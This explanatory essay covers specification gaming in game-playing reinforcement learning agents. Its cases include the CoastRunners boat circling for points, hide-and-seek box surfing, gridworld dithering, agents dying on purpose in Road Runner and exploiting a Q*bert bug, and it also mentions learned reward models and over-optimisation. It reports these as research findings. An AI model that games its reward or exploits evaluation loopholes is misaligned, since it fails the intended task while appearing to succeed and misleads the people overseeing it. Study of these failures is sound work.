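# How game-playing agents exploit hand-written scores, and whether judging enjoyment avoids the problem

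## How an agent learns from a score, and what counts as a specification failure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have long favoured games for developing the method because they take little computing power to simulate, often run faster than real time, and in most cases come with a score. Agents trained this way have beaten top professionals at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

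Agents have earned high scores while failing at the thing the score was supposed to measure. In the best-known case, a boat in a racing game circled for points and never finished the race. The hand-written rules for giving reward did not capture what their author wanted. One natural response is to write fewer rules and instead ask people whether the play looks good or the game is fun. Whether that removes the problem or only moves it elsewhere depends a good deal on how an agent learns from a score.

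### The learning loop

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek built by researchers at the AI company OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in an arena with movable boxes, ramps and fixed walls. Each game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. At each step an agent receives an observation consisting of the positions and velocities of whatever is in its line of sight, within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and readings from 30 range sensors. It then chooses an action. It can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can release it.

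After each action, hiders get +1 if every hider is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and seekers get the opposite. For the first 96 steps, or 40% of the episode, the seekers cannot move and everybody's reward is zero. That leaves 144 steps with rewards, so the most a team can score is 144.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In the hide-and-seek agents, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. Training makes actions more probable when they lead to more reward than the critic predicted, and less probable when they lead to less. Over hundreds of millions of episodes, this process can produce fairly elaborate behaviour.

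Some reward comes now and some comes later, so "more reward" needs an exact meaning. The usual one is the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, normally close to 1, that makes a distant reward worth somewhat less than an immediate one. Leroy (2020), in lecture slides on the experiment titled *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction*, writes the same idea recursively: the value of a situation is the reward for the best action there plus γ times the expected value of the next situation.

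In a made-up example, γ is 0.99 and finishing a level earns 50 points after 100 steps, so its discounted value at the start is 50 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 18. The level also contains a target that is worth one point and reappears every five steps. If the game has no time limit, an agent that stands next to the target forever collects 1 + 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ and so on, or about 20, which is more than it would get for finishing. Nothing in the formula marks this as a mistake, because the formula doesn't include the designer's reason for putting 50 points at the end of the level.

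*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the same general point that a policy optimises the reward as implemented, even if the designer intended something else. It recommends logging real measures of success separately from the reward. A rising reward curve looks the same whether the agent is getting better at the level or at standing next to the target.

### Points, bonuses and the intended goal

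People use "the objective" to mean several different things. One is the game's own points, which its designers wrote for human players. A human player knows roughly what a racing game is about before playing and treats the points as encouragement, but an agent has only the points. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way* that a game that teaches and rewards people well may not give a program a good learning signal.

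Shaping rewards are bonuses that researchers add for intermediate progress. They add them because the final goal may be so rare that an untrained agent never reaches it. If every policy the agent tries earns zero, there is nothing to tell a better policy from a worse one. (Bonuses of one particular mathematical form leave the best policy unchanged, and other bonuses can change it.)

The intended goal is what the people training the agent want it to do, including the parts they haven't written down, and usually they haven't written it down completely. In hide-and-seek, the reward covered only hiding and finding, with no bonus for touching a box. But the researchers also hoped the agents would use the objects inventively and stay within something like ordinary physics, and that was part of the intended goal.

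Points and bonuses are both hand-written scores, meaning that a person wrote the rules that compute them. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Ordinary players who score highly tend to play well, which is why the score looked like a sensible measure. But training searches a much wider range of behaviour than ordinary players show and keeps whatever scores highest, even if it isn't good play.

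A better learning algorithm can therefore produce worse behavior. *Specification gaming*, an article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI laboratory DeepMind, points out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, where a weaker algorithm would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designer wanted.

Their article also gives the usual definition of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their opening example, a simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it on another is fairly hard, and the agent instead collected the reward by flipping the red block over, which put its bottom face on top.

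"Reward hacking" is another name for the same thing, and most researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Some distinguish them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), for example, uses "reward hacking" to emphasize exploiting the reward signal or the machinery that evaluates the agent. Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2022, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. Write r* for the true reward and r̂ for the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that r̂ gives a strictly higher score to the one that is strictly worse under r*. A single such pair is enough, so the condition is easy to meet, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most practical reward functions meet it to some degree. The definition does not address whether training will actually reach the worse policy.

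### Flawed scores and flawed simulators

The score was wrong in the Lego case, but sometimes the fault is in the simulated world instead. The hide-and-seek agents show how hard it can be to tell which is at fault.

In early versions the arena had no edge, and some hiders learned to pick up a movable object, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run away with it for ever. This scored well under the rules, because a hider earned +1 for every step out of sight and the seekers were frozen for the first 96 steps. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story partly from OpenAI's post about the project, say the hiders always won this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site that reproduced OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, says they learned it only "in rare cases". The discrepancy is small, but it shows how such stories can lose qualifications as people retell them.

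Either the score or the world could be blamed. The score rewarded hiding, and the hiders hid, but one could say that the reward should also have covered staying in the arena, or equally that the arena should have had an edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers added both walls and a penalty for going outside. In the published version, that penalty is −10 for straying too far beyond an 18-metre square, ten times the size of the reward for a step of successful hiding.

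Box surfing appeared much later and is more clearly due to the simulator. By then the hiders had learned to build shelters out of locked boxes, the seekers had learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders had responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. After 380 million episodes, the seekers began to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, and ride it across the arena to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could grab it, push itself forward and take the box along. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built anything.

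The seekers were meant to find hiders, and they did, so there is no obvious way to fix this by rewriting the reward. The researchers' mistake was in the physics of movement. Quanta Magazine reported that they had not anticipated the behavior, and OpenAI itself described strategies that it had not known its environment supported.

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the flaw is in the score, which calls for revising what earns reward, or in the environment, which calls for fixing bugs or adding constraints. They call the boundary fuzzy and say that running away could have gone in either group. Krakovna and colleagues count both as specification gaming, since they include the choice of training environment in a task's specification, along with the reward. That seems right for most purposes, because in either case the agent scores well and somebody's unstated assumption turns out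 to be false. The distinction still matters for repairs, and when people's judgements replace the written score, because judging play better does not fix a faulty physics engine.

### Surprising play, and wrong goals under a right reward

Unexpected behaviour is not in itself a failure. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that spectators mistook for an operator's error. David Silver, who led the project, said in an interview that players learn to make this kind of move, a shoulder hit, on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth and won the game. A year later, the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by making enormous bets, sometimes around $10,000 into a pot of $100. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play, but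 high-stakes players now make them much more often.

Neither of these was specification gaming. The people who built AlphaGo wanted it to win at Go and rewarded it for winning at Go, so there was no gap to exploit. Only the way it won was surprising. Box surfing is harder to classify, because the seekers also won by unexpected means. It counts as an exploit only because the researchers wanted strategies that a person might try. Baker and colleagues present it as one of six stages in the growth of strategy, which is the paper's main result, but their closing discussion lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future work should prevent. Krakovna and colleagues place undesirable exploits and desirable novelty on one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. The same behaviour can even be desirable for one purpose and undesirable for another. For someone testing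 a learning algorithm, an agent that finds a loophole shows that the algorithm works.

An agent can also fail when the reward is perfectly correct. Suppose an agent in a platform game earns reward only for touching a coin, and the coin lies at the far right of every training level. A policy of running right collects full reward in training, but if the coin is moved, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent has learned a goal that matched the reward during training but does not match it elsewhere. One way to distinguish this from specification gaming is by how much reward the agent earns. The coin agent earns little once the coin moves, whereas the Lego agent earned a high reward throughout. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives a formal account that requires low true reward from a policy that appears to pursue some goal,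 although it sets no threshold for "low". Because the reward was already correct, a better score would not have helped the coin agent, though more varied training levels might have.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

It would be hard to write down a rule for "stylish driving", but most people can watch two short clips and say which is more stylish. The reason Krakovna and colleagues give for learning a reward from human feedback is that it is often easier to evaluate an outcome than to specify it.

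The standard recipe comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person sees two clips of an agent's behaviour and marks one as better, or the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discard it. A model then learns to assign a reward to each moment of play, so that the totals account for the person's choices. Write r(A) for the total the model gives to clip A. The link between totals and choices is

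$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time, because e² / (e² + e¹) is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and no difference gives 50%. Chess uses the gap between two players' Elo ratings in the same way, to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

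Fitting the model means adjusting its rewards until its predictions agree with the recorded choices. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives the loss to minimise, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 73% and the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and fitting moves the total rewards for A and B closer together or reverses their order. The agent then trains on the fitted reward model's output exactly as it would on a game's points.

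The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so totals of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as totals of 2 and 1. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not that either is good.

A reward model is still a proxy, and it can go wrong if the person misjudges what is on the screen or if the model generalises badly to play unlike anything in the clips. Dharna and colleagues argue that methods of this kind make the evaluator the target of optimisation. If training against a reward model continues for long enough, performance on the intended goal may stop improving and start to get worse while the model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law in which the measure is learned instead of written.

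### Enjoyment as a target

The rules of a game determine who has won, so a program can detect a win from the game's state, and anyone who doubts a proxy for winning can check it against actual results. The main problem with winning as a reward is that it comes too rarely for an agent to learn from.

Enjoyment is rarely hard to come by in that sense, but no variable in the game's memory records it. It is subjective and depends on people's judgements, so finding out means asking someone or measuring something that tends to accompany enjoyment, such as how long people keep playing. People also differ in what they enjoy. Suppose half of a group of players strongly prefer a puzzle level to a combat level, and the other half strongly prefer the combat level. The votes split evenly, so the Bradley–Terry formula fits a difference of zero and the reward model treats the levels as equally good, although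 nobody in the group thinks they are. A single total for each clip cannot distinguish a group of people who disagree from a group who are all indifferent.

Enjoyment may still be a safer target in one respect. Someone who watches a robot hand and thinks it is holding a ball can be wrong about the ball, but someone who has enjoyed playing a game for an hour can't be wrong about the enjoyment in the same way. If the intended goal is only that players enjoy themselves, their honest verdict is much closer to the goal itself than a points total is to good play. There is still a gap between that verdict and what the agent trains on, which might be a judgment of a ten-second clip, a stranger's rating, or a model's prediction of either.

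An agent that interacts with people can also change what they like, and more accurate measurement does not solve this problem. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that can earn high reward either by giving users good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Most people would say the nudging is wrong, but it is not obvious why if the only goal is to satisfy users.

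### The published cases

Most of what researchers know about specification gaming comes from collections of anecdotes. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list in April 2018 with about 30 entries. She drew on earlier lists and invited submissions, and the list had grown to around 60 entries by the time of the 2020 article. She included only clear cases of gaming and left out behaviour that was merely poor or surprising.

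The largest recent addition is *AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026 and co-written by Krakovna. It contains 26 accounts, of which 16 are new and told by the researchers who were there. The other 10 come from interviews, papers and blog posts. Twelve of the 26 appear under the heading of reward hacking. About half of those twelve take place in games, while others involve an image translator or an electronic circuit. The paper also includes Move 37 and Libratus, as examples of success.

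Dharna and colleagues reproduce the appeal they sent out, which asks for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached people directly, including some who had told them a good story over drinks at a conference. The collection therefore leaves out agents that simply learned to play a game as intended. The cases show that these failures happen to competent researchers and in many kinds of system, but not how often, since nobody counted the agents that played as intended. Where an account gives the rules of the reward, a reader can still check why the exploit was rewarded, and that check does not depend on how the story was selected.

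Measuring how often specification failures occur requires an experiment designed for that purpose. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that the known cases were mostly observed after the fact, and sets up a small simulated world with a deliberate gap between reward and goal so that the gap's effect can be measured exactly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests how readily trained language models exploit flaws in a task, using eight purpose-built settings, three of them coding tasks. Its rates are for language models given written tasks and do not carry over to an agent learning a game from its score.

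## The CoastRunners boat that circled for points

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish quickly and, if they can, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. In OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (21 December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described what happened when they trained an agent on those points.

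OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems play racing games. Clark and Amodei say they assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. For a human player it probably does, since someone racing along the route will hit targets on the way. But the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared a while after being knocked over. It learned to turn in a large circle there, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

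OpenAI reported that the agent scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. The second claim matters more because, if it is true, circling in the lagoon is a better policy under the score than finishing the race, whereas the 20 percent gap might only mean that the human players weren't very good. Clark and Amodei give no figures to support the second claim.

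The post leaves out most of what a research paper would contain. It doesn't give the learning algorithm, the training time, the number of runs, or the number of people who played for comparison. It also omits how many points a target is worth, how soon it reappears, whether finishing earns a bonus, and whether the race has a time limit. The published video leaves little doubt that at least one agent circled for points, but readers can't tell from the post whether it was one agent in twenty or all of them. Later accounts don't add these details. The only report on file for *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database is the same post, and an automatic classifier has labelled the timing "Post-deployment", although the boat was an experiment.

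Clark (2025) retells the story in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* with some details changed. In this version, the boat drove to the centre of the course, went through a single "high-score barrel", bounced into some walls and set itself on fire so that it could hit the barrel again. In the 2016 account, there were three targets in a lagoon, and the agent scored well despite catching fire. The earlier version is probably more reliable. If an agent loses no points for catching fire, the score gives it no reason to avoid fire, but no reason to seek it out either. Clark also recalls that when Amodei found the behaviour, he said he loved the boat because "It explains the safety problem".

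### Web game or Atari game

Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and connect it with the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test set of Atari 2600 games. Clark and Amodei describe it as part of Universe, a software platform OpenAI had released earlier the same month. An agent in Universe receives screen pixels as input and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it can in principle use any program that a person can.

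CoastRunners was more likely a browser game than an Atari one. Universe included both kinds, but OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) lists the Atari games separately from 1,000 Flash games, small games that ran in a web browser, and reports that OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning to "several racing Flash games". Clark, in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, also gives racing games as an example of what web games offered.

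A program can read signs of success in an Atari game directly from the game's memory. Flash games stored this information in too many different ways, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score off the screen, and 100 of the 1,000 games in Universe had rewards at launch. If CoastRunners was among them, the agent was trained on a network's reading of the score, which could be wrong. OpenAI later replaced Universe with a second collection of games and said it had been unable to get good results from the first, partly because detecting a game's state from the screen was often unreliable.

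The targets in the lagoon really did give the boat points, so its behaviour can be explained without a misread score. The mistake about Atari does little to weaken the argument that Dharna and colleagues build on it, since researchers used the game's own score as the reward on both platforms.

### When circling beats finishing

Since Clark and Amodei published none of the relevant quantities, all the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that one trip round the lagoon takes 20 steps and earns 3 points, that finishing the race takes 60 steps and earns a bonus of 10, and that the race ends at the finish line. Ignore any targets on the way. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and there is no time limit. The agent earns its first 3 points at step 20, the next 3 at step 40, and so on, so circling for ever is worth

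$$3\gamma^{20} + 3\gamma^{40} + 3\gamma^{60} + \dots = \frac{3\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}} \approx 13.5$$

Finishing is worth 10 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 5.5. For finishing to win, a bonus of B points has to satisfy

$$B\,\gamma^{60} > \frac{3\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}}$$

which means that B has to be greater than about 24.6. A designer who thinks of the finish as worth three or four trips round the lagoon would set the bonus at 10 or so and get a boat that circles.

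The result depends heavily on the targets coming back. If they never do, the boat can collect only 3 points in the lagoon, worth about 2.5 at the start. The best plan might then be to collect those points and go on to the finish. If the detour delays the finish by 20 steps, this plan is worth about 6.9, compared with 5.5 for going straight to the finish. Slower targets can also make finishing the better plan. If they take 100 steps to reappear, waiting in the lagoon for them is worth only about 3.9.

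A time limit also helps, because it caps the number of trips. The table shows how large the finishing bonus would need to be for races of different lengths, with the original 20-step loop.

| Time limit | Bonus needed with γ = 0.99 | Bonus needed without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | more than 11.2 | more than 9 |
| 100 steps | more than 15.6 | more than 15 |
| 200 steps | more than 21.3 | more than 30 |
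| none | more than 24.6 | no bonus is enough |

Without discounting, the loop's total grows for as long as the race lasts, so in an endless race it eventually exceeds any bonus. With γ = 0.999 and no time limit, the bonus would still have to exceed about 158, because future trips lose weight so slowly that even the thirtieth counts for more than half its points. The required bonus is smallest when γ is about 0.98, at a little over 20. Discounting more heavily raises it again, to about 231 when γ = 0.9, because the agent then gives almost no weight to a bonus 60 steps away, while the first points in the lagoon are only 20 steps away. A bonus of 10 is therefore too small for *every* discount factor, so adjusting γ cannot fix the game.

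Dharna and colleagues make a similar point without the arithmetic. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had had no lagoon or the targets had been somewhere else, and they conclude that one can't assess a reward function separately from its environment. "Three points for a target" is a good rule on some tracks, but whether it is good on this one depends on a timer and the lagoon, which the person choosing the reward may never have thought about.

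### The boat race on a grid

A year after the post, researchers at DeepMind built a much simpler version of the problem, in which every quantity is known. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of environments, each on a grid of at most ten cells by ten. In one of them, the boat race, the agent moves up, down, left or right around a track. Some tiles carry arrows that point clockwise, and the agent earns 3 points each time it enters one in the arrow's direction. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

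The researchers wanted the agent to complete laps as fast as possible, so they also kept a second score that the agent never saw. This score adds clockwise movement around the track and subtracts counter-clockwise movement. Having both scores let them measure the gap between the reward and the intended goal, which OpenAI's post could only describe.

The agent can exploit a loophole by stepping onto an arrow tile, stepping back off it, and repeating. Leike and colleagues say that this earns the same reward as racing. The loophole puts the agent on an arrow every second step, so a proper lap must do so as well. Over 100 steps, either policy collects 50 × 3 = 150 points, which the environments' default penalty of 1 point per step reduces to 50. In some of the other environments the penalty encourages the agent to finish early, but it makes no difference here because the episode always lasts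 100 steps. The two policies differ completely on the hidden measure, because every step forward in the loophole is followed by a step back.

In CoastRunners the loop scored more than the race, whereas here they tie. The reward here is still hackable in the formal sense, because a boat that raced properly but wasted a few steps would score less than one that went back and forth without a mistake. The tie alone would not meet the definition.

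Leike and colleagues trained two then-standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They ran each with 20 different random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99, and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. Both algorithms learned to earn a high reward but did poorly on the hidden measure. The researchers write that they "dither" instead of completing the race. They do not explain why both algorithms learned to do this when racing would have earned as much reward. Perhaps going back and forth between two cells is easier to learn than a whole lap.

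The experiment provides more information about how the agents were trained than the original post does. It isn't evidence that such loopholes are common, because the researchers put this one there deliberately, but it does show that exploiting one requires neither a complicated game nor a powerful agent. The agents used small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and they needed a fair amount of tuning to maximise even the visible reward.

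Leike and colleagues also attribute the problem to the reward not being "potential shaped". Leaving discounting aside, a potential-based reward is the change in a number assigned to each state. If stepping onto the arrow tile earned 3 points, stepping back off it would lose 3, and going back and forth would earn nothing. But a full lap also ends where it began, so if the numbers depended only on the boat's position, a lap would earn nothing either. To reward laps, the state would have to include how far the boat had travelled around the track in total, which is close to giving the agent the hidden measure as its reward.

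### What the agent could have known

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that it may seem unfair to judge an agent by a score it never sees. They ask how the agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth isn't an equally valid way to earn the reward. They answer that people's specifications will often be wrong, so we want agents that follow the spirit of an objective. That seems reasonable, but the agent still needs some way to get the information missing from the specification.

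In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues show why an agent can't learn from the score alone which points its designers intended. They distinguish the reward an agent observes from the true reward its designers had in mind, and the CoastRunners boat is their first example. In the lagoon the observed reward is high, but the true reward is always zero because the boat makes no progress and loses the race. The boat can't tell from its score whether the mistake is in the lagoon's points or the course's. They then prove that if the two rewards may be related in any way, no agent can do well in general. Every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward, compared with the best policy, is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

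Another weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning is that the agent learns how good a situation is only by being in it. The boat scores well whenever it is in the lagoon, and it gets no evidence elsewhere that this score is misleading. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent should also be able to learn about a situation from outside it, for example by watching what a person chooses to do or by receiving a careful human evaluation. They also consider having the agent pick at random among options whose reward is good enough, rather than seek the highest reward. This may help if good options greatly outnumber corrupted ones, so it might well work on a track with many decent ways to score and one lagoon.

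### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Two of the three remedies in the original post use this kind of outside information from people. In the first, the agent learns from demonstrations. Clark and Amodei reason that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitates them would too. Universe was well suited to this because people and agents used the same screen and controls, and OpenAI could record a person's play by saving the data that passed between the person and the game.

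But OpenAI mostly used demonstrations to give the agent a sensible starting policy. The agent first imitated people, then trained on the game's reward in the usual way. Clark describes the same two stages, and explains that imitation helps in games where a long sequence of actions comes before the first reward. Demonstrations remove the incentive to exploit a score only if they replace the score. In CoastRunners, an agent that trained on the score after imitating people would start out racing, but circling would still earn more points, and further training could teach it to circle.

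Clark and Amodei discuss transfer learning more critically than the other remedies. An agent would train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. Most racing games are about finishing the race, so the inferred reward might favour finishing even if this game's points did not. The idea fitted OpenAI's larger plans for Universe, and Clark hoped that agents would learn the basic principles of racing by playing many racing games.

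Clark and Amodei admit that the inference could be wrong. An agent might train on many games in which driving off the road carries a small penalty and conclude that it matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher. They also mention a less obvious danger, which is that a neural network that infers the reward may be badly wrong on some unusual inputs, known as adversarial examples. The inferred reward could then be very high in situations that correspond to no sensible goal. An agent that searches for high reward would have every incentive to find these situations and exploit them as the boat exploited the lagoon, but nobody could locate them by looking at a map of the track. The same worry applies to a network trained on people's judgements, although Clark and Amodei raise it only for transfer.

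Human feedback is the third remedy. People could rate whole episodes or share control with the agent while it plays. Clark and Amodei suggest that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have been enough to stop the boat from going in circles. This is plausible, since anyone who watched for a minute would see that the boat was not racing. But they did not test it on CoastRunners, and their only caveat is that all these methods may have shortcomings. Leike and colleagues warn more specifically that an agent can still exploit a learned reward that is slightly wrong where people have given too little feedback.

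## Dying, looping and glitches for points in Atari games

Like OpenAI's boat, several of the many agents trained on the Arcade Learning Environment's 60 or so Atari games have found ways to score that have little to do with playing well. The accounts tend to be short, often a paragraph in a paper about something else, but most explain enough of the rules to show why the behaviour earned points.

### What clipping does to the points

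The Atari environment became a standard test because it offers many different tasks, nearly all of which already have a score. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) learned to play many of the games from the screen image, using the same network design and settings for every game. Nobody had to write a separate reward for each one. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the reward at each frame is usually the increase in the score.

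Some games award one point at a time and others award thousands. A network learns by correcting its predictions in steps, and a step size that suits small rewards is far too large for big ones. DQN therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to +1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) found that the typical size of the corrections varied across 57 games by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and by almost four with it.

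Clipping also changes the agent's objective from the game's score, already a proxy for good play, to a proxy for that score. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the agent then maximises how often it receives rewards and ignores how large they are. By their figures, a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, so the most valuable ghost is worth 64 pellets in the game's score but only one after clipping.

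Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, give Bowling as an example of the damage done by reward clipping. A perfect run of strikes earns one large reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1. Knocking the pins down a few at a time earns many small rewards, so the agent learns to avoid strikes and spares, and a more skilful agent would avoid them more reliably. The researchers who clip the rewards are responsible for this wrong objective, since the game's designers rewarded strikes generously.

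Clipping does little harm in many other games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Clipping can even produce higher scores. In Time Pilot, an agent that van Hasselt and colleagues trained without clipping learned to shoot the mothership quickly and advance to the next level, which looks like better play. The agent trained with clipping ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but it scored more in the long run.

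### Road Runner: dying to replay the first level

In Road Runner, the player controls a cartoon bird chased by a coyote. The bird earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the coyote, and it usually loses a life by touching him. On level 1, it can easily outrun him. Yet Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) report in *Trial without Error* that agents learn to die there on purpose. Dying at a precise moment makes the game repeat part of level 1, and an agent that has not mastered level 2 earns more points by replaying that part than by going on.

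An agent can score more by dying to repeat level 1. Suppose it has three lives, the repeatable part of level 1 is worth 3,000 points, and it scores 1,000 points per life on level 2. If it goes straight on to level 2, it scores 3,000 + 3 × 1,000 = 6,000. If it dies twice in level 1 first, it scores 3 × 3,000 + 1,000 = 10,000. Going straight on is better once the agent can score more than 3,000 points per life on level 2.

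On this account, the main problem is that the agents fail to explore, or at least to learn the second level. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum that no human player would be stuck in. Any small change to the policy lowers the score, although a very different policy would raise it. They add that the game gives agents a reason to stay alive, but the agents don't become good enough to learn this. The researchers only divided the Road Runner rewards by 100, so clipping didn't cause the behaviour. The scoring still contributes to the problem, because the agent gets points again for ground the bird has already covered.

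Saunders and colleagues cite *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), by Marc Bellemare and others, for the Road Runner exploit. The paper is about exploration and covers the exploit only in an appendix, in what Bellemare and his co-authors call a rough taxonomy of the games. They define a "score exploit" as maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective, and list eight games in which even simple random exploration finds one: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up n Down. They don't describe what the agents did in any of these games or how many agents did it, and the detail about dying comes from Saunders and colleagues.

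The two groups may have had different tricks in mind. Some researchers end a training episode whenever the agent loses a life, so the agent gains nothing from points it might earn after dying. Bellemare and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, A3C, both ways. It averaged about 41,000 points in Road Runner when a lost life ended the episode and about 37,000 when play continued. The first setting also removed some randomness from the game, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that agents can reach high scores without any incentive to die.

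*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also reports that agents typically learn a score exploit in Road Runner that "differs greatly from human play", and describes the resulting policies as superhuman. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the exploit is a trap for weak players. But the best human demonstration in that experiment scored only 20,200 and came from a very small set, so beating it doesn't show that the exploit is the best way to play.

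### Q\*bert: a free life and a blinking screen

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with an evolution strategy. It makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network and lets each play one episode. It then combines the alterations from the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to the better ones, to make the next network. It does not try to work out which actions earned the reward. Each copy's weight depends only on its rank, so by their formula the top copy gets about 8% whether it wins by ten points or by a million.

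The agents trained on unclipped rewards, and each episode continued through all of an agent's lives so that it could learn strategies involving more than one. One agent unexpectedly learned to collect some points, stop trying to complete the level, and wait for an enemy to come right up to it. It then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The points for killing the enemy were enough to earn an extra life, which replaced the one the agent had lost. The agent repeated this over and over.

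This looks like a wrong objective. The game gives points for killing an enemy and an extra life for enough points. Each rule is reasonable, but together they let the agent kill itself without losing a life overall. Whether a stronger agent would still do this depends on how fast the cycle earns points compared with the later levels. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report neither that comparison nor how often the behaviour appeared.

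The second exploit used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before the episode reached its 25,000-step limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say they don't know why this happens.

They trained three agents with their own method and three with a more specialised evolution strategy from OpenAI, which they had reimplemented, and tested each final policy in 30 games. These are the average scores after the longer training period, with the runs in order of score:

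| Training run | Basic evolution strategy | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Second | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Third | 5,137 | 4,300 |

Only one of the six averages is high enough to suggest the bug, and even that agent couldn't trigger it reliably, scoring low in 22 of the 30 test games. If those games averaged 10,000 points and the other eight averaged 960,000, the overall average would be about 263,000, which fits the table. The training method may partly explain this unreliability. Each copy played only one episode, so a copy that triggered the bug by luck ranked as high as one that could do it every time.

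Even an agent that played the later levels better would score more by triggering the bug. In experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, A3C averaged between 15,000 and 19,000 points in Q\*bert, so the bug yielded around fifty times as many points as fairly competent play. An agent that could trigger it at will would presumably do so in every game, and the natural remedy is to fix the program.

Bugs can also give a good agent a low score. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Asterix the emulator sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million, apparently because the counter overflows. Their agent was playing almost perfectly, but its reported score kept dropping to what looked like a random number. They found the same bug in Video Pinball and Defender, and suspect that it has distorted other researchers' published results.

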